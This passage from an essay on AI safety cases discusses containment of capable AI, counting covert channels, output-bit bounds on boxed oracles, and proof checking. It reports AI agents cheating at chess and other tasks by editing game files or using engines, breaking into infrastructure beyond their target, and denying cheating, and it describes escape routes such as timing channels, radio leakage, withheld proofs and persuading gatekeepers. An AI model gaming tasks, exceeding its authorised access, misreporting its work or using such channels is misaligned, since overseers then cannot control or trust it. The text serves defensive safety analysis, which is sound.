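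Yudkowsky's rule for safety arguments is to be conservative about calling a domain narrow, and to flag every step that relies on its being narrow. Treating a narrow domain as rich leads to unnecessary work or to giving up a usable system, but the opposite mistake is much worse because it leaves a gap in the argument where its authors have stopped looking.

In the safety case for the company's coding agent, one step might read: "The agent can send data out only through the code repository, and engineers review everything that leaves it." The word "only" makes this a claim about narrowness. A flagged version would add that the authors listed the routes by reading the network configuration and have no separate reason to think the list is complete. Searching for words such as "only", "all", "cannot" and "no other" is a good way to find unflagged claims.

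Flagging steps adds no support for them, but it lets reviewers know which ones to attack and lets the authors know which ones to recheck when the company installs a new model or cable.

### Chess as a game and as an event

A chess player in the real world has many options that are not in the rulebook. The player could annoy the opponent, offer them an easy win in a later game, or switch pieces while the opponent looks away. More drastically, the player could drug the opponent, bribe the referee, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

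People do use such options. Schneier's blog page *Entries Tagged "chess"* includes a 2015 report about a tournament player who never left his seat, kept a thumb under his armpit and blinked strangely. The referee concluded that he was reading signals in Morse code. A metal detector led to a pendant containing a tiny video camera, wired to a box under his arm.

AI models have also acted outside the rules of a game. In early 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI agents, told seven language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine stronger than any human. The models moved by typing commands into a computer and could reason in a text box. Time (2025) reported that in one game it was losing, OpenAI's o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. It then edited the file that stored the pieces' positions, and Stockfish resigned. According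 to Fortune (2025), models also cheated by using Stockfish to choose their moves.

Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model. o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of them and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded, and the other five models did not try unless the researchers gave them hints. Palisade later revised its paper and added OpenAI's newer o3 model. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports the revised results, in which o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won by normal play, while o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told Time to treat the original numbers as approximate, because developers change their models without telling anyone.

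Some readers objected that the instructions were ambiguous. Palisade had told the models to win, not to play chess as well as they could, and a person given the same instructions and a command line might also look for another way to win. This is a good reason not to call the models malicious, but the domain still wasn't narrow, because the models could act on the computer that contained the chess game. The experiment is weaker evidence about containment, since people could easily have predicted that the models might edit the files.

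Even in tic-tac-toe, a model can choose to tamper with the game. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) described a lost position to three models, in which the opponent threatens to complete two diagonals and the model can block only one. The description also listed the files that ran the game and a command for editing them. o3-mini chose to edit a file in 37.1% of its answers, R1 in 27.5% and o1 in 17.5%. A system prompt about always finding a "creative way to win" raised the average to 77.3%, while no model chose to edit without a system prompt. The models had no real computer to act on, so these are only stated intentions. When instructed never to consider a losing move, the models often chose to quit the game, which Malmqvist also counts as gaming the task.

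#### Newer results

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent agents in ten categories of task, each with a planted opportunity to cheat. In the board-game category, the agent starts from a favourable position in chess or Go and can find a file that reveals how to reach a game engine. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to use the engine. GPT-6 Astra tried in 25% of games, GPT-6 Sol in 82% and Grok 4.7 in all of them. But DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated every time in five of the other categories, including creative writing and locating photographs.

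The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Phan and colleagues found that cheating at chess fell sharply when they changed one sentence of an earlier study's prompt to ask for a demonstration of chess ability against other players instead of a win over the best chess algorithms. Muse Spark 1.3's cheating rate in board games rose from 50% to 94% when the researchers replaced its developer's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, with a general-purpose one. In echohive's very small pilot, *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, GPT-6 Astra used the opponent's engine in three games out of ten, and in none out of ten after a prompt that proposed an agreement based on honesty.

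More capable agents may also have more options in the same environment. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came across fewer of the planted clues than newer agents did, and acted on fewer of those they found. A setting that was narrow in practice for an older model may therefore not be narrow for its successor. Training also seems to affect how willing models are to use the options they have. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. In every pair, the trained model exploited flaws in its instructions more often, by between 32% and 170%.

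AI models also cheat outside games. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. Agents in a test with reduced safeguards broke into the research infrastructure and then into a separate company, in what Phan and colleagues call the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

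Developers have made progress since then. That incident prompted a test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. Yet in October, Astra reportedly downloaded a leading human-written bot during a StarCraft tournament and ran it (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft*, 2026).

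A low cheating rate is useful evidence that an agent won't take an option, but it can't support the claim that the option doesn't exist. A safety case that depends on that claim needs a separate argument for it.

### The circuit that became a radio

The options in these experiments were files and programs that a person could have listed. In an older experiment, an evolutionary search found options in the hardware itself. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. An oscillator normally gets its timing from a capacitor, but Layzell wanted one without any.

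Layzell gave an evolutionary algorithm ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The algorithm generated circuits, tested each one on the real board, and bred new circuits from those with the highest scores. A circuit scored well for a steady output close to 25 kilohertz. Because almost no random circuit oscillates, he also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started.

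Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. But some high-scoring circuits were not oscillating when the researchers examined them. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. These signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The tracks of the printed circuit board, connected to an open switch, served as the aerial. When someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

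Other circuits depended on things that no designer would have counted as parts. Some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them stayed plugged in, because current flowed through it to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They would start again with the iron on or off, but only if the switches were set in the original order. Even the ordinary successes were hard to explain. The researchers simulated one circuit with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real one, and the simulated version did not oscillate.

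The algorithm had no information about radio and no goal of deceiving anyone. It was an extremely weak searcher compared with a superintelligence, but it still found a channel that the experimenters' description of the problem didn't include. The result is limited as evidence because Layzell deliberately let the transistors behave in ways that ordinary design forbids, and the circuits were fragile. Conventional digital chips push each signal firmly high or low, which makes small outside influences much less likely to matter. Engineers can therefore make a physical domain narrower, but they then have to show that the restrictions hold.

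Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible for a simulation to produce a new kind of sensor in this way, because the experimenter decides beforehand which outside influences the simulation includes. Software can be a narrow domain for the same reason. But software runs on a physical machine, and Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a tic-tac-toe program that uses the machine's transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

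### One chance in three

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that almost all real-world problems are in rich domains, or could be for all anyone knows. Because "almost all" and "could be" are vague, he says people should assign at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a proof oracle, a machine that may only output checked proofs.

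History gives the best reason to take the possibility seriously. People in the tenth century could not have set sensible limits on what twentieth-century technology could do, even though they had the same kind of brain as the people who built it. The evolved circuits also support Yudkowsky's premise that most things in the real world affect many others.

The figure of one in three doesn't follow from any of this. Nobody has taken a sample of supposedly narrow domains and counted how many turned out to be rich. The famous surprises are a biased sample, because researchers rarely write papers about searches that found only what they expected. "More complicated" is also ambiguous. A machine that picks one of a thousand prewritten answers has far fewer possible outputs than a proof oracle, but nothing checks that the answer it picks is true, so it could fall on either side of the threshold.

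Yudkowsky was also unsure about the best case, an AI inside a computer with no rich way to communicate. He asked whether the highest reasonable confidence in having contained it would be more like 20% or 80%. The one-in-three figure is best read as his judgement of how much doubt to start from.

The exact number matters less than it seems. If a safety case relies entirely on having listed all the agent's options, a one-in-three chance that the list is incomplete leaves at most 67% confidence in that step. Even a one-in-20 chance would leave at most 95%, which is still poor if the harm is catastrophic and irreversible. The chance that the list is incomplete is not the probability of a disaster, because an uncontainable agent may not aim to cause harm, and the missing options may be harmless.

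### What physics and chemistry rule out

The comparison with the tenth century does not hold in every domain. If it did, no safety argument could ever exclude anything, because unknown facts might always provide a way around it. Chemists have measured the rules of chemical reactions very precisely and know how they arise from the behaviour of atoms. They can therefore say with great confidence that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. A person in the tenth century had no comparable grounds for saying that a machine could not cool a house.

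Later discoveries also tend to leave well-tested results intact within the range where they were tested. Einstein's physics replaced Newton's, but engineers still use Newton's to build bridges. Yudkowsky mentions one weak piece of evidence about undiscovered physics. If such physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places no one had visited before, it would be even harder to explain why no aliens have arrived.

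Bounds like these work without containment, because the people writing the safety case don't need to know what the agent will try. But they do need to word the bound carefully. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold by firing lead nuclei past each other at nearly the speed of light. That doesn't contradict the chemists, who were talking about chemical reactions. And if the worry is that someone will pay the price of gold for a bar of lead, chemistry is little help, because an agent could deceive the buyer or bribe the person who tests the metal.

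### Testing a narrowness claim

Suppose a club wants to exhibit a powerful chess AI. The AI runs on a sealed computer with no network connection and shows one move at a time on a screen. The organisers claim that it can affect only the game.

They should begin by listing every channel between the computer and the rest of the world, including unintended ones. With about 30 legal moves to choose from, the AI can convey log₂ 30, or roughly 5, bits of information with each move. But it can also choose when to move. If an observer can distinguish 1,000 delays, timing can carry about 10 bits a move, twice as much as the choice of move. The organisers could close most of that channel by showing every move after the same fixed delay. The list should also include the computer's log files, its power cable and anything people plug into the computer after the exhibition.

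The hardware and its surroundings need their own check because a diagram of the software leaves them out. This check covers the argument's assumptions about the chips, the power supply and the equipment nearby. Layzell's group discovered some of their circuits' hidden dependencies by unplugging things, and the organisers can do the same. Unplugging things can reveal a dependency, but it can't show that there are no others, especially if the AI has a reason to behave normally during the check.

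Besides the opponent, a technician reads the error messages, spectators see the screen, and someone decides whether to connect the computer to the internet for an update. The organisers should write down what the AI can show each person and what that person can do. If any of them can open the sealed computer, the claim depends on how that person would react to anything the AI might display, and human psychology is a rich domain.

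Two people can list the channels separately and then compare. If one finds 12 channels, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, they have found 14 between them. A standard method for estimating animal populations from repeated catches puts the total at 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, which suggests that one is still missing. The method assumes that the two people miss channels independently, but both are likely to miss the same obscure ones, so the true number is probably higher.

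The organisers then have to ask what would happen if they had missed a channel. If the worst result is an unfair game, they can replay it. If a single missed channel could cause irreversible harm, they should treat the domain as rich and look for protection that doesn't depend on the list. For example, they could never put the club's membership records on the chess computer, so that it can't leak them even through a channel nobody thought of.

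## A worked example: a machine that may only output checked proofs

The organisers of the chess exhibition list an AI's channels and try to close them. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* goes much further and cuts an AI's output to one bit. It is an unfinished dialogue between Alice, who wants a safe AI, and Bob, who looks for the assumption each of her designs still depends on.

### From answering questions to a single bit

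Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions. Her design doesn't assume that people can trust an AI to act in the world, but it gives up everything an AI acting in the world could do for them. Bob thinks that could include protecting them from other dangerous AIs, and he says the loss wouldn't be worth it if the design were only 0.01% safer. The design still assumes that its builders can give the AI the goal of only answering questions, which is hard to define.

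Alice then puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for the answers. She no longer has to assume that the AI's goal is right, because an AI with the wrong goal couldn't leave the chamber or handle objects. But people have to carry out its recommendations themselves. Bob points out that the currents in the computer's transistors affect the radio waves leaving the chamber, so Alice adds three layers of simulation and tells the AI nothing about its hardware.

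Bob next objects that the AI can manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice offers not to tell it about humans, which would also make it much less helpful on subjects like medicine. Bob replies that it could deduce a lot from its own code.

So Alice limits each answer to a few bits. Safety then no longer depends on people being able to read whatever a superintelligence writes without harm, but they can't get explanations, designs or anything else that doesn't fit on a short list of options. The AI could still send information by choosing when to answer, so Alice fixes the time of each answer. This removes the assumption that the timing is harmless, and only makes the system somewhat slower.

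Alice would use the few bits to ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of its trouble with AI. She thinks this is safe because the AI can't coordinate with future AIs. Bob says it can, so it might pick the policy that ends with a hostile AI in charge. Nobody could check the answer, so she is relying on the AI's goals again.

In Alice's last design, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI tries to prove it from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard foundation for mathematics. A checker reads the proof, outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and is then burned with thermite. Alice no longer has to assume that the AI is honest, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. But she can now ask only questions that people can state as theorems, and nobody sees the proof.

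Bob agrees that this "might actually work" but thinks it is useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. He says most of the work at MIRI is thinking up theorems, so Alice's machine would have advanced MIRI's research by perhaps a week or a month. Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems. Bob objects that this would give the AI a rich output channel again, with many ways to influence how people design future AIs.

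### What the AI can still choose

If the theorem has no proof, a correct checker will report 0 whatever the AI wants. If a proof exists, the AI can submit it or withhold it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, an essay about machines like Alice's, warns that an AI could withhold proofs to steer people towards other questions, and eventually towards a plan of its own. With 20 provable theorems, it could choose any of 2^20 patterns of ones and zeros. The essay suggests replacing AIs that seem to be withholding proofs, or committing beforehand to which question will follow each answer, but it still calls the problem "a potentially fatal obstacle".

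A one-bit machine can also be more useful than Bob allows. A commenter on the Arbital dialogue notes that people can get a long answer one bit at a time, by asking whether there is a solution that starts with 1, or with 0, and so on. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* adds that they could ask for the shortest solution and, if several are equally short, the first in alphabetical order. Only one answer is then correct, so the AI can't choose between a harmless design and a dangerous one.

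For this to work, the AI must also prove its "no" answers, because otherwise it could fake a "no" by staying silent. The essay proposes interactive proofs, in which a weak but trusted checker puts randomly chosen questions to a much more powerful prover. A false claim will almost certainly fail the check.

The harder problem is to state mathematically what people want. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, said he would be "extremely interested" if proving theorems could save the world without anyone needing to explain them to humans. He didn't know how to build such an AI safely.

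### A bound for a k-bit channel

A message of k bits is one of 2^k possible messages. Suppose that people picked the message by flipping coins, and that the chance of a catastrophe would then be p. If message i leads to catastrophe with probability q_i, then p is the average of all the q_i:

p = (q_1 + q_2 + … + q_(2^k)) / 2^k

The q_i therefore sum to 2^k × p. None is negative, so none can be larger than the sum, and even the most dangerous message leads to catastrophe with probability at most 2^k × p.

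The AI may also know things that people don't, such as which engineer is on duty, and choose its message accordingly. In each situation, the danger from the worst message is at most the sum of the dangers from all the messages. Averaged over the situations, that sum is again 2^k × p, so the bound holds however intelligent the AI is.

For p = 10^-9, the bound grows quickly:

| k | Possible messages | Highest chance of catastrophe |
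|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 × 10^-9 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 10^-3 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | no bound, because 2^k × p is more than 1 |

English carries roughly 10 bits a word, according to *A Boxed AI*, a forum post about how much it is safe to let an AI say. At that rate, the guarantee runs out after three words. Three words may still be safe, because the true risk reaches the bound only if almost all the danger is in one message. The post's own upper limit is 140,000 bits, based on a role-play in which a person playing an AI took about 14,000 words to persuade a gatekeeper to release it.

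Some useful questions have few enough possible answers for the bound to help. One commenter on the post suggests asking an AI to choose the best of ten vaccines and the number of weeks between doses, from one to 12. There are 120 possible answers, so the bound is 1.2 × 10^-7, and doctors could run a trial before relying on the answer. The post's author suggests asking which ten of 200 lines of research deserve more money, but that question has about 2 × 10^16 possible answers, far too many for p = 10^-9 to give a useful bound.

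#### No other channel

The bound assumes that the AI can affect the world only through the k bits. Another commenter considered a three-bit tic-tac-toe move that the AI may make at any time within one millisecond. A millisecond contains about 2 × 10^40 Planck times, a tiny unit of time in physics, so the move and its timing could together carry about 137 bits. Counting in Planck times is extreme, but even an ordinary clock that records nanoseconds would distinguish a million moments in that millisecond. This adds 20 bits to a yes-or-no answer and raises the bound from 2 × 10^-9 to about 2 × 10^-3.

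Asking more questions also makes the message longer. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a case where five bits are considered safe but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. If two AIs each supply five bits, the two halves could be harmless separately and dangerous together. The bound then has to use k = 10, with p estimated for a random ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose settling the first AI's reward and shutting it down before asking the second, so that neither gains from cooperating. This works only if each AI cares about its own reward and nothing that happens afterward, an assumption about goals that the bound doesn't need.

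#### A correct p

Nobody can measure a p of 10^-9 by experiment, because it would take about three billion random messages without a catastrophe, so the safety case has to support the value by argument. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives some support for a small value by describing conditions under which random behaviour is safe and catastrophe comes from competence. In the paper's example, an AI maintains the software of an electricity grid. The engineers would hardly ever accept random changes, but a capable AI rewarded for reducing outages might loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and so risk a huge blackout. The paper's argument doesn't provide a number for p.

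The right number also depends on what people will do with the message. If an engineer will turn off a reactor's cooling when the answer is "yes", an answer chosen by coin flip will lead to that half the time. Any error in p is also multiplied by 2^k. If a safety case uses a p of 10^-9 but the true value is 10^-7, a 20-bit message could carry a risk of about 10% instead of the stated 0.1%.

For one theorem, Alice's machine has k = 1, so it can at most double the risk of a random answer.

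### What people checked in the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. Alice's machine would have output only a 1, whereas Alpöge published 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

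Lean has a small core program, called the kernel, that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the kernel's result doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof. The same is true of Alice's checker.

The people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

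- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully checked that Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
- Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

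In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports checking the proof himself at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted every one when he rechecked them. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written checker called nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results the proof depends on. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed all six kernels Rubinstein used.

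The formal statement needs its own check because a computer will accept a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. The statement still compiles, even though it has no valid proof.

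Some statements are much harder to check. The same post describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of it more than a year before Alpöge's proof. As in Alice's design, people had settled the theorem's statement before the AI proved it.

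### What people still have to trust

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the check's result to be reliable. It includes the formal statement, the axioms, the kernel, the surrounding software and the hardware.

Alice asked whether the hypothesis is provable in ZF alone, but Lean's axioms are somewhat different. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a 1997 result that translates a version of Lean's logic into set theory. The translation needs ZF, the axiom of choice and "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. The proof may not need these additions to ZF, but Lean's acceptance doesn't show whether it does.

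#### Bugs in the checkers

The kernel has had serious bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, but it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check part of a complicated kind of definition, which let users prove a false statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

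A version of nanoda that was a week out of date also accepted the false proof. It had a different bug, which let through the part of the proof that Lean's kernel never inspected. The two checkers' failures were therefore not independent.

Soon afterwards, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He prefers systems with very small kernels, which leave less code to trust. De Moura responds to this kind of worry by noting that a researcher at OpenAI then used AI to find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. Independent checkers can therefore help a good deal, even though they failed in the Collatz case.

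Software outside the kernel can also mislead people. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, found a bug in how Lean splits up text that made it display check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The kernel's logic was not at fault.

#### Tools for untrusted proofs

Lean's developers have since built tools for checking proofs from untrusted sources. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that exports a proof and checks it again in a sandbox isolated from the rest of the machine. A "paranoid" setting also checks the proof with four more kernels and runs Lean's own kernel with extra protection, so that corrupted memory stops the check instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

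One of the added kernels, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if the set theory behind the proof is consistent. The proof removes the need to assume that the kernel has no programming mistakes. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have a bug, so Joachim Breitner, who led the work, used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language. The second version, con-ron, uses a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

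Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. If the adversary model includes a hostile Claude, con-leche shouldn't count as fully independent evidence about another proof by Claude. It would be better to rely more on checkers such as nanoda, which has a different author. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

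The many checks of the Riemann proof leave no serious doubt that it is correct. Maier reports that Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who ran many of them, put the chance of anything fishy at "approximately zero". Repeating the checks on different machines also makes it very unlikely that a hardware fault affected the result.

### People can read this proof

Alice's design destroys the proof, while Alpöge published his. A theorem can have an enormous number of valid proofs, and the kernel will accept any of them, so the AI has a lot of freedom in choosing which one to write. If each line of the 76,000-line version left the AI just one free yes-or-no choice, the proof could carry 76,000 bits. With p = 10^-9, the k-bit bound gives no guarantee once k reaches 30.

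Some of this freedom could let a proof affect the computer that compiles it. Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, and Xena advises people to compile AI-written proofs in a sandbox because the code could in theory delete their files. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked an exported version of the Riemann proof that contained no code to run, but someone had to compile the original to make the export.

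The proof can also influence its readers. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler claims, which it doesn't yet prove. Alpöge had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, also drafted with Claude, but chose not to publish it. Alpöge says he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument, and Maier wrote two days after the release that nobody could explain the argument from end to end. People trying to understand the proof will therefore depend heavily on AI explanations.

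Lean's check doesn't cover those explanations. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about the equations of fluid flow doesn't match its written proof. An AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but the written proof may still be wrong.

There is no sign that Claude hid anything in the Riemann proof, but a safety case can't use Lean's approval as evidence that it didn't, because Lean's kernel checks only whether the theorem follows from the axioms. A company that wanted Alice's guarantee for its own theorem-proving AI would have to delete each proof after checking it. Mathematicians would probably hate this, since they want to know why a theorem is true.

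## Limits that hold however capable the adversary is

Lean's kernel applies the same rules to a proof whether a student or a superintelligence wrote it. Premises like this are valuable in a safety case because they don't depend on the adversary's skill, which is the hardest part of the adversary model to estimate. Another such premise is that a ten-bit message can't carry a whole 131-bit password, which is true whatever model sends it. The premise that an agent won't find a way round a filter does depend on skill, so it may be true of this year's model and false of next year's.

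A limit like this stays true however capable the adversary is, but a safety case that relies on it can still fail. The safety case may misstate the limit, or the limit may not apply to the machine that was actually built, and a capable adversary will look for that mismatch.

### Four kinds of limit

Logical proof provides the most reliable kind of limit. If someone has proved that a program sorts every possible list correctly, no adversary can find a list that makes it fail. The proof can be wrong if the proof checker has a bug, as Lean's did in the Collatz case. More often, the theorem is true but isn't quite what the safety case needs.

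Information theory limits what anyone can learn from a message or send through a channel. In a one-time pad, the sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never reuses the key. Every message of that length is then equally consistent with the scrambled text, so even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns only its length. This is also a theorem, but it ranks below pure logic because it depends on facts about the world, such as whether the key was random and used only once. In the 1940s the Soviet Union issued duplicate pages of key, and American codebreakers eventually read at least parts of about 3,000 secret messages.

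Well-tested physics limits what a machine can do with a given amount of energy and time. Erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, this is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. A computer that erased one bit for each possible 256-bit key would need about 3 × 10^54 joules, more than the Sun gives out in 10^20 years.

That calculation assumes a machine that tries the keys one by one and erases a bit each time, so it doesn't prove that nobody can find the key. A large quantum computer could search 2^256 keys in roughly 2^128 steps, and in principle a computer can work without erasing bits. The cipher may also have a weakness that makes the search unnecessary.

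Physical limits on leaks have a similar problem. Arbital mentions that a computer can transmit on mobile phone frequencies by accessing its memory chips in a particular pattern. A metal cage would block the radio waves, but the designers may have overlooked some other route.

Conjectures about computational difficulty are the least reliable of the four. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only if nobody can quickly find the prime factors of a very large number. Nobody has proved that this is hard for ordinary computers, and a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. Much of the evidence for such a conjecture is that good mathematicians have looked for a fast method and failed. Relying on one is therefore close to assuming that the adversary won't think of a fast method either, even though the conjecture looks like a law of mathematics.

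A limit that holds against any adversary is better than an impression that a system is too complicated to break. The German Enigma cipher machine scrambled letters with rotating wheels, and its designers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. This made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant that the machine never encrypted a letter as itself, which helped codebreakers a great deal.

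### What the fortress proof left out

The builder of the password machine in the fortress had correctly proved that the program could reply only "Yep" or "Nope". If an attacker could have observed only those replies, each "Nope" would have ruled out one password, and a million guesses would have had about a 1 in 4 × 10^33 chance of including the right one. But tiny differences in how long each "Nope" took revealed the password letter by letter.

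The attacker can measure timing differences over a network that the builder thought were too small for anyone to detect. Averaging many replies makes this possible, because the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. If network delays vary by about a microsecond, the average of a million replies varies by only about a nanosecond. Adding a random delay to each reply would only make the attacker take more measurements. Having the program always reply after the same fixed time removes the difference.

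Arbital's cryptographer explains what the builder should have proved, which is that nothing an outsider can observe depends on the password until someone enters it. Let O(p, g) be everything an attacker observes when the password is p and the guess is g. The machine is secure against this kind of attack if

O(p, g) = O(q, g)

for all passwords p and q and every guess g that matches neither of them. The builder's proof establishes this if O means the text of the reply. The equation is false if O also includes the time of the reply.

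Early Unix computers had the same kind of leak. They ran a slow password check only if the login name existed, so an attacker could discover valid names by measuring how long failed logins took.

A proof covers a model of the system, and the builder's model left out timing. He could add timing and prove the stronger theorem, but the new model might still leave out the chip's power consumption. A reviewer of a safety case should therefore check what the proof assumes an adversary can observe, as well as whether the proof is valid.

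### The assumptions behind seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. On some processors the proof extends to the binary code that the machine runs, so users don't have to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a public list of what they do have to trust:

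- The assembly code is correct. On ARM processors this is about 340 lines, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of startup code load the kernel and put it in the right initial state.
- The developers have found all the conditions needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs. The proof checker doesn't force them to be complete here.
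- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or don't misbehave.
- The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. Only the proof of confidentiality needs this assumption.

The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false. Their confidentiality proof covers places inside the kernel where one program could leave data for another, but it doesn't cover timing. The proof is valid, but its conclusion applies only to the channels in the model. The developers also assume that their logic is consistent and that the proof checker works, though they advise worrying about the other assumptions first.

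Spectre, a family of hardware flaws made public in January 2018, lets attackers exploit a channel of this kind. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched may stay in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker's program can then time its own memory accesses to work out what the processor fetched, and so read another program's secrets. This can happen even if the C code is correct and the processor returns the right result for every instruction.

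Spectre lets an attacker read memory but not change it. It can therefore leak data despite seL4's proof of confidentiality, but it doesn't contradict the proof of integrity, which is about what programs can alter. A reviewer can work this out from seL4's published list of assumptions, which ties the assumption about leaks to the confidentiality proof alone. A vaguer warning that "hardware flaws are out of scope" would have left both proofs in doubt.

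Researchers are trying to close the gap with "time protection", mechanisms that stop programs from affecting each other's timing through shared hardware. Ordinary memory protection doesn't do this. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) points out that just accessing memory changes the state of the hardware, which another program can detect as a difference in speed. The mechanisms exist for seL4, but verifying them requires more than the old proof that the code behaves correctly. *Refining seL4’s Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) explains that researchers must also prove that the C code touches only the addresses in its own partition.

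### When a conjecture turns out to be false

After Karatsuba refuted Kolmogorov's conjecture in 1960, mathematicians kept finding faster ways to multiply. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two n-bit numbers to about n log n log log n. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method that takes about n log n steps.

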